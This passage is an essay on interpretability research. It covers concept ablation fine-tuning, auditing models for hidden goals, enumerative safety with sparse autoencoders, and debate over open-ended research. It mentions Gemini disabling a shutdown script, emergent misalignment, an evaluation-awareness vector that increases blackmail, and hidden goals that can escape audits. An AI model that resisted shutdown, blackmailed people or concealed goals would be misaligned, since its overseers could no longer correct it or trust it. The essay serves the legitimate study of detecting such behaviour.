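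Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang worked on a related problem in a project that Google DeepMind researchers supervised. They wanted to fine-tune a model on data in which every example contains an unwanted cue, without changing the data or having the model learn the cue. For a highly capable model, the cue might be a hint that the model is in a training environment. Several ideas failed, including removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the model.

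The method they settled on, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), removes the directions from the activations instead. If the columns of a matrix V are directions of length one, at right angles to one another, that together span the unwanted concepts, this replaces each activation x with

x′ = x − VVᵀx

Since x′ has no component along those directions, the model can't use them at that point to fit the training data. Google DeepMind says the method can, for example, prevent emergent misalignment.

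Someone still has to choose which concepts to remove. Before anyone knew about emergent misalignment, a developer fine-tuning a model on insecure code would have been unlikely to think of removing a malicious persona. A developer who inspected the directions that fine-tuning was strengthening might have discovered the persona in time. CAFT and SHIFT can act on a known influence or one found by an earlier search, so whether they require discovery depends on what the developer already suspects.

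### Oddities and audits

Researchers trying to explain a model's odd behaviour can't yet specify the concept that would explain it. They can sort conversations by whether the behaviour occurred, but they can't label the cause until they have a hypothesis. They can often form one by reading the conversations, as happened when Gemini disabled a shutdown script.

One of the DeepMind authors who replied to Marks agreed that black-box methods can answer many questions about why a model does something, but thought this might change. They were unsure whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need only limited access to a model, or that don't need a lot of resources up front.

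A commenter on Google DeepMind's post suggests that black-box methods may become less effective as models become more capable. One such method, writing the first words of a model's reply, may draw out secrets partly because current models don't guard against it, and more capable models might. The commenter proposes testing this now by teaching a model about the method, then comparing black-box methods with ones that read activations.

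In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) compares studying a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives only a little information, and the resulting picture may be misleading. A debugger shows the program's state directly and can simultaneously expose several wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. The analogy holds only as far as interpretability tools show a model's state as faithfully as a debugger shows a program's. SAEs don't yet do this, because they omit part of each activation and the descriptions of their latents can be wrong.

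Researchers can often correct a wrong explanation of odd behaviour, because if the fix based on it fails, they will see the behaviour again and can look for another cause. A wrong explanation is more serious if the fix hides the behaviour but leaves its cause in place.

An audit in which researchers don't suspect a particular problem requires discovery by definition, though not necessarily an unsupervised method. The researchers have no odd behaviour to compare with normal behaviour, and labelled probes can cover only concepts someone has already listed. Black-box tools did best in AuditBench, while natural language autoencoders did better than other interpretability tools in an audit where the auditors couldn't search the training data.

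A miss is also much more serious in an audit than in monitoring. If an audit misses a hidden goal, the developer releases the model with that goal in every copy, and there may be no symptom to prompt another look until the model acts on it. This can justify an expensive method with a low success rate if it finds goals that cheaper methods miss. Suppose black-box tools would find a hidden goal 60% of the time and an unsupervised method would find it 15% of the time. If their successes are independent, using both raises the success rate to 66%. If the unsupervised method succeeds only where the black-box tools fail, the rate rises to 75%, and if it succeeds only where they also succeed, the rate stays at 60%. The methods' individual success rates are therefore not enough to decide which to fund.

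### Listing every feature

Showing that a model has no dangerous goals requires far more than finding one it does have. Enumerative safety is the hope that researchers could list every feature of a model (every concept it represents) and conclude that the model is safe if none are dangerous. Marks said he had underestimated how many people valued SAEs as a step towards this. Enumerative safety depends on resolving superposition, which means separating concepts that share the same neurons. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, presented this work as a foundation for interpretability's longer-term goals.

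An audit can succeed with an incomplete dictionary, because a single useful latent may lead to the goal. Enumerative safety can fail because of a single omission. It requires that:

1. The list includes everything the model represents that could affect its behaviour.
2. Each description is accurate for all inputs, including those nobody has tried.
3. Dangerous goals appear as individual features and don't arise from combinations of harmless ones.
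4. Whoever checks the list recognises a dangerous feature.

Current SAEs don't meet these conditions. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues used left 1–15% of the variance in the activations unexplained. A latent's description can also be accurate for English text but not for French, as with the latent for living rooms.

The size of the list is another obstacle. Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents. A person who spent one minute on each, working 2,000 hours a year, would need about 280 years. A language model could read them instead, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless latent in 1,000, people would have about 34,000 false alarms to investigate. Checking for dangerous combinations would also mean considering about 580 trillion pairs.

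Google DeepMind thinks that neural networks have some legible structure that accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messier rules that also matter for performance. Interpretability has made little progress on the tail, and the team is willing to use strategies that ignore it or limit its effects. These strategies are reasonable when the aim is to explain an oddity, but someone arguing that a model contains no dangerous goal can't simply ignore part of the model.

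### Full understanding as a goal

Gao still wants part of the field to aim at fully understanding neural networks, and argues that researchers can measure their progress. In one kind of test, they explain when each feature is active, replace the model's real activations with ones predicted from the explanations, and check whether the model still performs as well. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests Gao knows of, so researchers rely on weaker ones for now.

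Researchers have made progress on small problems. According to Gao, a well-known 2022 study explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between tokens), each of which has 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it did so by training new models to be interpretable instead of explaining existing ones. If this approach scaled, developers might be able to make stronger claims about models built to be interpretable than about the models they have now.

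A commenter on Gao's post doubts that anyone can be certain of the answer to even one question about a large model. Certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer, which means accounting for all of the model's detail. Arguments that fall short of proof face practical problems such as self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers switch off one part. The commenter adds that if the aim is only reasonable confidence, it isn't clear how ambitious interpretability differs from the pragmatic kind.

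Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether researchers might find valid explanations for many small sets of inputs but no single explanation that covers them all. A claim that a goal is absent would then hold only for the inputs they had covered, and a dormant goal could become active on others.

Marks had not counted on a complete list. He thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. Incomplete dictionaries are a serious problem for enumerative safety, but audits can still sometimes succeed with them, and researchers can still test explanations separately.

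### The uses that nobody listed

A list of safety uses, like a list of labels, leaves out whatever nobody foresaw. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post, whom others call Richard, argues that choosing research by its expected route to impact steers people away from important scientific contributions. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed the theories. Other commenters reply that most progress comes from incremental work, and that curiosity also drove much of the AI research that led to today's risks.

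David Bau, one of the researchers behind SHIFT, answered DeepMind with a story about glassmaking. By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, which had obvious practical value. According to *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope and impressed the Venetian Senate by showing it ships 50 miles away. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

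A reader objected that this made Galileo sound idly curious, when he had long wrestled with the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed that some questions matter more than others and revised the text. The correction brings the story closer to DeepMind's position. Galileo didn't know what he would see, but he knew of the dispute over whether the Earth orbits the Sun, which his observations might help settle.

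Google DeepMind concedes that undirected exploration may produce the most important insights, and says its own researchers disagree about how much of it to do. The team still thinks the field does too much, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. It advises them to start in a setting where something important is likely to turn up, explore freely for a fixed period, and then find an objective task that can validate what they have learned. The team aims to limit its own exploration to two weeks, with one fixed-length extension if no such task has emerged by then.

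Researchers can choose the validation task after making the discovery, and it may be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do. DeepMind asks only that some of the evidence come from outside interpretability's own concepts. It considers a latent whose top examples suggest evaluation awareness weaker evidence than a vector that is made from prompts about evaluation and increases blackmail. Blind audits also count as objective tasks, so requiring validation doesn't restrict researchers to concepts they named in advance.

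If every week of exploration has the same chance of success, a researcher loses nothing by switching to an equally promising topic after two weeks. But if understanding builds up slowly before producing results, a time limit may end a project just before it succeeds. DeepMind acknowledges that the month or two of open-ended work on the assistant character might have led nowhere if the researchers had tried to define tasks from the beginning. It considers looser limits justified for that team, which has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, but not for most researchers.

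The case for curiosity is a good reason to keep some people on open-ended work, as DeepMind accepts, but it doesn't show that they should use an unsupervised method. Researchers found emergent misalignment, for example, by reading a fine-tuned model's answers, and the SAE helped to explain it only afterwards.
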